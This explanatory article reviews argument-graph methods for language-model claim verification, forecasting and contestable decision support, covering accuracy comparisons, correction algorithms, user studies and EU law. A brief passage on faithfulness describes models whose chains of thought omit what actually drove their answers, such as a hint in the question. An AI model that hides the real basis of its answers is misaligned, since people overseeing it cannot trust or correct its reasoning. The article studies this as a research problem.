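Training clearly improved the argumentative method. On the 750 claims, the best trained scorer reached 0.677, and its 95% interval (0.643 to 0.712) is entirely above the one for Qwen's own scores (0.549 to 0.620). Fine-tuning on the labels reached 0.659, and the difference between it and the best trained scorer could easily be chance. On AVeriTeC, the best direct method did slightly better than every argumentative one, but the difference was again within the margin of error.

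The result on the 750 claims also depended on how the scorer was trained. Of four trained scorers, one reached 0.677 and the other three stayed between 0.584 and 0.590, about the same as with no training. The successful one had learned from arguments that GPT-5 wrote, whereas the direct methods had learned only from labels, so it may have benefited from a much stronger model's knowledge. In both the training and test sets, the true and false claims came from one collection and the uncertain ones from another, which covered debating topics such as whether robots improve product quality. A scorer could therefore learn to recognise debating topics instead of weighing the arguments, though a model fine-tuned on the labels could learn the same shortcut. AVeriTeC is the better test because all its claims came from one collection.

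The scorer that produced the most accurate verdicts was worse than untrained Qwen at ranking individual arguments by quality. The researchers had GPT-5 write arguments of decreasing quality and measured how well each scorer reproduced that order, with 1 for perfect agreement. Untrained Qwen scored 0.878, and the scorer with the most accurate verdicts scored 0.709. When the researchers also trained that scorer to rank arguments and to give paraphrases similar scores, its agreement rose to 0.921, but its verdict accuracy on the 750 claims fell from 0.677 to 0.584.

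Training the model to write better arguments, with Qwen's own scores, raised accuracy only from 0.585 to 0.591 on the 750 claims. When the researchers repeated the scorer experiments with another small model, Gemma-4-E4B, the best of the trained scorers did worse than Gemma answering directly on both test sets (0.517 versus 0.524 on the first and 0.404 versus 0.444 on the second).

### Several models' arguments in one graph

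A single model may miss an argument that another would find. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) each write up to three arguments about a claim. They combined the arguments in one graph, had a stronger model (GPT-4o mini) score them, and used DF-QuAD to compute the verdict. They tested this system on 500 claims from each of the three sets used for the first ArgLLMs.

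When the claim started with a neutral score, one layer of arguments gave accuracies of 71.5% on common misconceptions, 69.5% on multi-step questions and 58.0% on medical claims. A majority vote of the three small models scored 72.4%, 64.2% and 57.0%, so the graph helped mainly with the multi-step questions. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, accuracy with two layers rose to 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%. This beats a majority vote of three ArgLLMs, and Ng and colleagues present it as a clear improvement over earlier methods. But GPT-4o mini alone scored 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0%, so the graph raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on misconceptions and lowered it by 2.7 points on medical claims, perhaps because the small models know little about medicine.

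MArgE also did better than most debates between two of the small models with GPT-4o mini as judge. With Llama and Phi, debate accuracy on misconceptions ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%, depending on which model argued for the correct answer and which spoke first. MArgE scored about 82% with the same two models. The two methods used different arguments, so this is less direct evidence about the algorithm than Han and colleagues' comparison. But steadiness is an advantage when nobody knows in advance which debate setup will work.

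Combining models makes repeated arguments more likely, and five copies of one objection can reverse a DF-QuAD verdict. Ng and colleagues therefore tried merging arguments with similar meanings. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, which suggests either that repetition was not a serious problem in their graphs or that merging also removed useful differences.

### Forecasts

Forecasting offers a fairer test of contested claims, because people disagree beforehand and the outcome later shows who was right. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) proposed a method in which people or AI agents argue over time about the probability of an event. The method flags forecasters whose behaviour seems irrational and combines the forecasts of the rest.

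Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, applied a similar idea to language models. They call a forecast coherent if it is on the same side of 50% as the strength that DF-QuAD computes from the model's own arguments. In one example, Mistral gave an event a 40% chance, but DF-QuAD computed a strength of 0.6 from its arguments, so the forecast was discarded. GPT-4o mini was right on 69% of 2,923 claims overall and on 80% of the 1,716 where its forecast was coherent, which implies that it was right on only about 53% of the other 1,207. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning that a forecast may be wrong, but it does not supply a better forecast for those claims. Discarding the forecasts closest to 50% might work equally well and would not require any arguments.

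The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The 2,923 claims came from only 595 questions, because each possible answer became a separate claim. If one answer to each question came true, about 80% of the claims were false, and labeling every claim false would have been more accurate than all four language models, which scored between 69% and 77% when answering directly.

*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) describes a second system, which merges graphs from several agents, some of which can read news summaries. On the same 2,923 claims, using one-layer ArgLLMs with a neutral start instead of asking the model directly lowered Mistral's score from 77% to 65% and Mixtral's from 75% to 67%. It raised Llama 3's score from 75% to 78% and GPT-4o mini's from 69% to 74%.

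Adding news helped more consistently on 388 claims from the forecasting site Metaculus, where accuracy with Gemma-2 rose from 68% to 81%. That gain reflects the added evidence rather than the algorithm. Combining two agents sometimes gave higher accuracy than either agent alone, but sometimes lower. For example, two-layer graphs from Mixtral and Llama 3 scored 56% and 63% separately on the larger set, but 43% when the system merged them and averaged the scores of similar arguments.

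### The rule, the starting score and the arguments

A claim's starting score, or prior, has the largest and most consistent effect in these studies. The table compares each graph's accuracy with that of the model that supplied the prior. The MArgE figures are for graphs with two layers of arguments, averaged over its three sets of claims.

| System and source of the prior | With the graph | Source asked directly |
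|---|---|---|
| Qnt-Arg, neutral 0.5 | 74.75% | – |
| Qnt-Arg, DeepSeek | 75.30% | 74.38% |
| Qnt-Arg, Perplexity Decider | 78.41% | 76.99% |
| MArgE, neutral 0.5 | 64.9% | – |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 78.5% |

Replacing a neutral starting score with a good model's rating added 3.7 points for Qnt-Arg and about 14 for MArgE. Adding the graph improved on that model alone by 0.6 to 1.4 points. When DeepSeek supplied everything, Qnt-Arg did slightly worse than DeepSeek using chain of thought and about a point worse than a majority vote over five DeepSeek answers. Some of the gain with Perplexity Decider may also come simply from consulting two models. Han and colleagues report that averaging the two models' direct scores did less well than Qnt-Arg, but they don't say by how much.

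Better scoring matters too. Scoring each argument separately from its bearing on its target improved Qnt-Arg by 1.7 points, and training the scorer added up to about nine points on the 750 claims. The second gain depended on the rule, because the scorer was trained through DF-QuAD. But a rule can be useful for training without being the correct way to weigh arguments. Scorers trained through quadratic energy did better in some configurations and worse in others.

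The choice of rule mattered more in MArgE. When GPT-4o mini rated the claim, DF-QuAD was between three and six points more accurate than quadratic energy. Suppose GPT-4o mini rates a claim "probably false", which MArgE converts to 0.25, and the small models supply five supporters and two attackers, all at 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, the supporting force is almost 1 and the attacking force is 0.96, so they nearly cancel out and the claim ends at 0.28. Under quadratic energy, the three extra supporters raise it to 0.89. DF-QuAD probably did better because extra arguments add little once a side has a few strong ones, so the claim stayed closer to the strongest model's rating. This is a reason to prefer DF-QuAD in MArgE, but it is little evidence that the rule weighs arguments well.

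### What a decisive test would need

The models in these experiments were small, old or, in DeepSeek's case, run without step-by-step thinking. More capable models might write better arguments and so make the graph more useful, but they might also leave the graph less to correct, as happened where Perplexity Decider was already confident. The existing results can't show which effect would be larger.

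A better experiment would use a leading reasoning model and questions that nobody could answer when its training ended. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes ForecastBench, which continuously collects such questions and scores forecasts once the answers are known. The researchers would fix every setting in advance, then give the same evidence and arguments to the algorithm and to a judge with time to reason. They would also test a plain weighted average of the same scores, to see whether DF-QuAD's formula contributes anything.

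Each method should get the same amount of computation, since writing and scoring dozens of arguments takes far more than asking a model once. Without a graph, the obvious way to use that computation is to ask several models and take the median of their answers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* cites earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as that of a human crowd. A graph that is no more accurate than this median would need some other advantage to be worth using, such as making the reasoning easier to correct.

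The experiment would also need about 2,000 questions to reliably detect a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two methods that disagree on a tenth of the questions. It should score probabilities as well as verdicts, because scoring only verdicts gives a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast the same credit when the claim is true. The researchers would first have to convert DF-QuAD's strengths into probabilities, using earlier questions with known answers.

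## Can people understand and correct the reasoning?

Even if an argument graph is no more accurate than the median of several models' answers, people might prefer it because they can see the reasoning behind its verdict and correct mistakes. People who lose a dispute usually want to know why, and a graph seems well suited to showing the reasons. However, it shows only part of the reasoning, and researchers have hardly tested whether readers can find the mistakes in it.

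### Where the explanation stops

Developers of argumentative LLMs (ArgLLMs) call the graph a faithful explanation by construction, because the algorithm computes the verdict from the graph alone. This is true of the step from the graph to the verdict, which anyone can recompute.

The graph does not show why a language model chose the arguments in the earlier step or scored them as it did. In the drinking example, the supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. Suppose the model had raised the supporting argument's score from 0.65 because the user mentioned enjoying wine with dinner. That would have changed the verdict from "false" to "true", but the graph would contain only the higher score, without the reason for it.

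Similarly, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites two papers from 2025 on this problem. Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought fail to mention factors that affect a model's answers, and Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model faithfully. For instance, a model might pick up a hint in the wording of a question and then justify its answer on other grounds.

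A graph limits this problem better than a chain of thought does, because a hidden influence can affect the verdict only through an argument, arrow or score that the user can change. But the user still has to notice that a score is wrong without knowing what distorted it.

The largest gap in the explanation is the claim's starting score, which accounted for most of the first ArgLLMs' accuracy but isn't based on any arguments. If the model gives the claim a starting score so high that the arguments can't change the verdict, that score is most of the explanation for the verdict.

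### The case that contestable AI needs argumentation

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) treats explanation as one of four requirements for contesting a decision. The other three are grounds for objecting, a way to interact with the system, and the system's ability to revise its decision when an objection succeeds. Explainable AI does not usually require that last ability.

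Their example is a system that recommends loans only for people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. One common kind of explanation scores how much each fact about an applicant influenced the recommendation, and would show that career breaks counted against them. The system's rules would be more useful to an applicant who had taken parental leave, because they show that the system makes no exception for it. The applicant could then object to the rule itself, and the bank could add an exception.

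Leofante and colleagues think argumentation is ideally suited to this process because it can cover every part. Objections and replies are both new arguments, and the algorithm recomputes the decision when someone adds one. Researchers have also developed rules for dialogues between agents, methods for repairing inconsistent knowledge, and several forms of explanation, including records of disputes like the discussion games for grounded semantics.

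The word "needs" in Leofante and colleagues' title is stronger than their argument supports. The loan system in their example uses three ordinary rules, which the applicant can contest without a graph. An applicant could also appeal to a loan officer, and the paper does not compare the two. Leofante and colleagues accept that other formal methods could help and that researchers still have to build working systems as evidence for their view.

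### Working backwards from a desired verdict

A user who thinks a verdict is wrong may not know which part of the graph caused it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm to help. In the paper's graphs, each arrow has a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies an argument's strength before that strength counts for or against the target. The user names the final strength the claim should have, and the algorithm looks for weights that produce it.

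It helps to know first which strengths a claim can have. The claim is strongest when every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is weakest when attacks on the claim and supports elsewhere in the graph have a weight of 1, while supports for the claim and attacks elsewhere have a weight of 0. Yin and colleagues prove that, in graphs without loops, any strength between these two can be reached with some set of weights.

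The algorithm then changes each weight very slightly and measures how fast the claim's strength responds. For an arrow *r*, this rate is

(strength after adding ε to the weight of *r* − original strength) / ε

where ε is a tiny number. The algorithm adjusts every weight in proportion to its rate, keeps the results between 0 and 1, and repeats until the claim is within 0.01 of the target.

In the drinking example, suppose both arrows start with a weight of 1. Under DF-QuAD, the rate is 0.425 for the arrow from the cohort studies and −0.35 for the arrow from the genetic studies. Changing the weights can move the claim's final strength anywhere from 0.15 to 0.925. Suppose a user thinks it should be 0.40 instead of 0.575. Many pairs of weights would produce 0.40. The algorithm can't raise the weight of the genetic studies, which is already 1, so it lowers the weight of the cohort studies to about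 0.59. The user can then ask whether the cohort studies deserve that little weight, which is a more useful question than whether the verdict feels wrong.

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size. It always reached the target, in under 1.5 seconds on average. However, they always set the target halfway between the lowest and highest possible values, so they knew a solution existed. Real users may ask for a value that no choice of weights can produce. In the paper's own example, a film has a rating of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3. Removing the support from the film's acting lowers the rating only to 0.802, and judging from the other figures in the example, no choice of weights could bring it below about 0.78. To reach 0.3, the user would have to change the film's base score or add a new argument.

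In 2026, Kampik, Yin and colleagues presented a related method that instead finds changes to the arguments' starting scores. According to Imperial College London's summary, the method often succeeds on layered graphs but still has limitations on graphs in general.

Both methods start from the conclusion the user wants, so they help a wine merchant who dislikes the answer as much as a doctor who has spotted a real flaw. Rago and colleagues had a similar worry in 2016, when they worked backwards from a desired ranking. The tests also used random graphs with no content, so they could not show whether people would find the suggested weights sensible.

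### Corrections that carry over to other cases

If a user corrects an ArgLLM's graph, the language model may make the same mistake on the next question. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval to avoid this by building one general graph for each possible decision and reusing it for every case. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

A language model first listed the treatments mentioned in four clinical guidelines. The researchers kept nine, including surgery, two doses of radiotherapy and several drugs. For each treatment, the model wrote arguments for and against it, and gave each argument a base score and a condition under which it applies. One argument, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of general functioning.

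When a new patient arrives, a language model reads the description and fills in a list of facts, such as age and tumour location. An ordinary program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments that bear on them, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment from the remaining arguments. This design makes the explanation more complete, though a gap remains. If no condition mentions the patient's sex, for instance, sex can affect the recommendation only by distorting how the model fills in some other fact.

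Dejl and colleagues wrote 360 patient descriptions, one for every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. They labelled each of the nine treatments for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", using rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed. The table shows the share of these 3,240 labels that each method matched, with a range for methods tested in four variants.

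| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLM adapted to several treatments | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval, each treatment starts at 0.5 | 69.1–84.9% | 78.9–88.2% |
| ArgEval, model scores each treatment | 44.3–69.2% | 62.8–76.9% |

The best of ArgEval's 16 variants matched 88.2% of the labels, 14 more than the better of the two plain models, but only one other variant beat that plain model. Small design choices had large and inconsistent effects. Giving gpt-oss a template of critical questions, such as whether the patient has any contraindications, raised its match with the labels from 69% to 80% with one layer of arguments but lowered it from 85% to 70% with two.

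Letting the model set the treatment's starting score made ArgEval much worse, although it had made the first ArgLLMs more accurate. Dejl and colleagues suggest that this is because a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient. ArgEval has to set the starting score before it receives any information about the patient.

The measure is also lenient. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match "recommended", scores from 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe recommended", and scores from 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. The researchers therefore also measured how well each method ranked the treatments. The best ArgEval variant scored 0.977 out of 1, compared with 0.958 for the better plain model. ArgEval was also cheaper to run, as even its wordiest variant produced less than half as much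 text as the least wordy plain model.

### One good correction, and one bad one

A middling variant of ArgEval, which matched 80.1% of the labels overall, ranked surgery and the higher dose of radiotherapy too high for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. In the graph for the higher dose, the researchers found two sound objections about age, but four supporting arguments outweighed them. They raised the objections' scores slightly and lowered the supporting arguments' scores.

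The mistake about surgery had a different cause. The graph already contained the right objections, but the language model had failed to apply them to tumours in the thalamus. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to fill in. After both changes, the system matched 87.8% of all the labels, a gain of about 250 labels.

This shows that a correction to one case can improve many others, which isn't possible with an ArgLLM, but the test probably exaggerates the effect. The 360 patients are combinations of a few attributes, so a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, and one clarification could correct the advice about surgery for up to 120 patients. Real patients differ in many more ways. The researchers also knew the right answers and chose the changes themselves, so the case study doesn't show whether a busy doctor would find the same faults.

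A wrong correction would spread just as far. If a doctor mistakenly edited the same description so that tumours in the thalamus counted as safe to remove, the system could start recommending surgery for all 120 of those patients. The proof that DF-QuAD responds to corrections in a predictable direction doesn't prevent this, because the rule responds to bad corrections in the same way. The mistake would stay in ArgEval's shared graph until somebody noticed it, whereas with an ArgLLM it would affect only one verdict.

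Even a correct change can make other recommendations worse. For example, lowering the scores of arguments for the higher dose also lowers that treatment's score for younger patients to whom the same arguments apply. The overall result improved in this test, but the researchers knew this only because they had labels for every patient. A hospital could keep a set of past cases with agreed answers, rerun them after each proposed edit, and have a second doctor review every recommendation that changed. Rerunning the cases after a change to scores would take very little computing, because the program can recompute the results without calling a language model.

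### What happens when people read the graphs

No published study appears to have tested the full combination that supporters recommend, in which a language model writes the graph, an algorithm computes the verdict, and a user can edit the graph and see the verdict change. ArgEval leaves user studies to future work. Several experiments have tested parts of the combination.

In the closest study, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 Americans were given 15 puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, read an AI system's reasoning, and could then change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as a graph of premises, objections and conclusions, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

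On verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, people who saw the graph were 14 percentage points less likely to follow wrong reasoning than people who read the text, and 13 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. The benefit appeared only on hard puzzles, but each person saw just one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning, so the evidence for a difference between hard and easy puzzles is weak. On visual puzzles, which required people to complete a pattern of shapes, the graph made them 23 points less likely to correct an error.

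People did not prefer the format that helped them. Those who used graphs for verbal puzzles found them less satisfying and more demanding than text, while those who used them for visual puzzles found them more helpful. Developers therefore can't tell whether a graph helps by asking users if they like it. The graphs also seem to have suited some people better than others. With a graph, participants who enjoy effortful thinking became less likely to accept wrong reasoning, but also more likely to reject correct reasoning.

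This is encouraging for argument graphs, since disputes are mostly verbal. But a careful reader could check every step of the puzzles because each contained everything needed to solve it, whereas a reader of the alcohol graph can't tell from the graph alone whether the genetic studies are sound. Wang and colleagues also didn't use scores or a computed verdict, so their results concern how the reasoning is laid out, not formal evaluation.

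Showing people arguments on both sides does not reliably help them. Miller proposed *Evaluative AI*, in which AI systems present evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people who used such a system made no better decisions than people with no AI or with other kinds of AI support. Participants had to click on each piece of evidence to read it, and the number they opened ranged from none to eight.

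Lindsay, Toni and colleagues (2025) applied ArgLLMs to questions about whether a statute supports a legal conclusion and found them about as accurate as chain of thought. According to Imperial College London, legal experts then reviewed 20 explanations in a small pilot and judged the arguments on the correct side to be sound and faithful to the law in 17 of them. This is a good sign for the quality of the arguments, but it covers only those on the correct side. To catch a wrong verdict, a user has to recognise that the arguments on the winning side are bad.

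Readers may also see a different dispute from the one the algorithm evaluates. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) reports that people may interpret statements and the relations between them in ways the researchers did not intend. Gorur, Rago and Toni showed that forecasts are more accurate when they agree with the forecaster's own arguments, but found in user experiments that people do not generally keep the two consistent. Someone who doesn't expect a verdict to follow from the arguments may not see a mismatch between them as an error.

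*On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman, 2017) notes that people often need considerable training to use argument graphs well, and recommends explaining the results in ordinary language instead. A language model could now write such explanations easily, but it could also leave out the argument that decided the verdict, just as a chain of thought can leave out what determined a model's answer.

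### What the law requires

European law gives people some rights to contest and understand automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Leofante and colleagues quote its requirement that the person have "at least the right [...] to contest the decision". The article could cover a refused loan, but it would not cover a conclusion about whether moderate drinking protects the heart unless, for example, an insurer used that conclusion to set someone's premium automatically.

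Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, a person seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include some used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

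It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Annex III systems. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, has the same two dates and no separate one for Article 86. The article is not in the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems, so the general date seems to apply to it. But a company could answer a request today by saying that the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so people may not be able to rely on the right until December 2027.

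Neither article requires an argument graph. A company can honor a right to contest a decision by having an employee reconsider the case. A graph would be a convenient way to set out the main elements of a decision, but it is an open question whether "the model scored this argument 0.85" would count as a clear explanation of an element.

### A study with planted mistakes

To find out whether people can correct the reasoning, researchers could take contested claims that later evidence has settled and give participants verdicts that are wrong half the time. Each participant would see one of four versions:

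- the verdict alone;
- the verdict with the arguments as ordinary text;
- the verdict with a scored graph that they can read but not change;
- the same graph with controls for editing it, and a verdict that updates.

Some of the wrong verdicts would come from mistakes the researchers planted, such as a missing objection, a reversed arrow, an inflated score or an argument repeated in different words. Others would come from a language model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Participants should include people with strong opinions about the claims, because they have a reason to change a verdict they dislike, even if it is right.

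The researchers should count separately how many wrong verdicts people fix and how many right ones they overturn. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds that final accuracy is the most common measure but doesn't show whether people accepted the AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The researchers should also record the time taken, because Vasileiou and colleagues say that inspecting and correcting arguments might take longer than working without the system. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong verdicts that people fix would take about 400 judgements of wrong verdicts per version, and more if each person's answers tend to be alike.

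Comparing the text with the readable graph would show whether the layout helps, as it did with the verbal puzzles. Comparing the two graphs would show whether editing and recomputing add anything. The researchers could then apply each participant's edits to new cases, as ArgEval does, and count how often one person's correction makes the next person's verdict worse.
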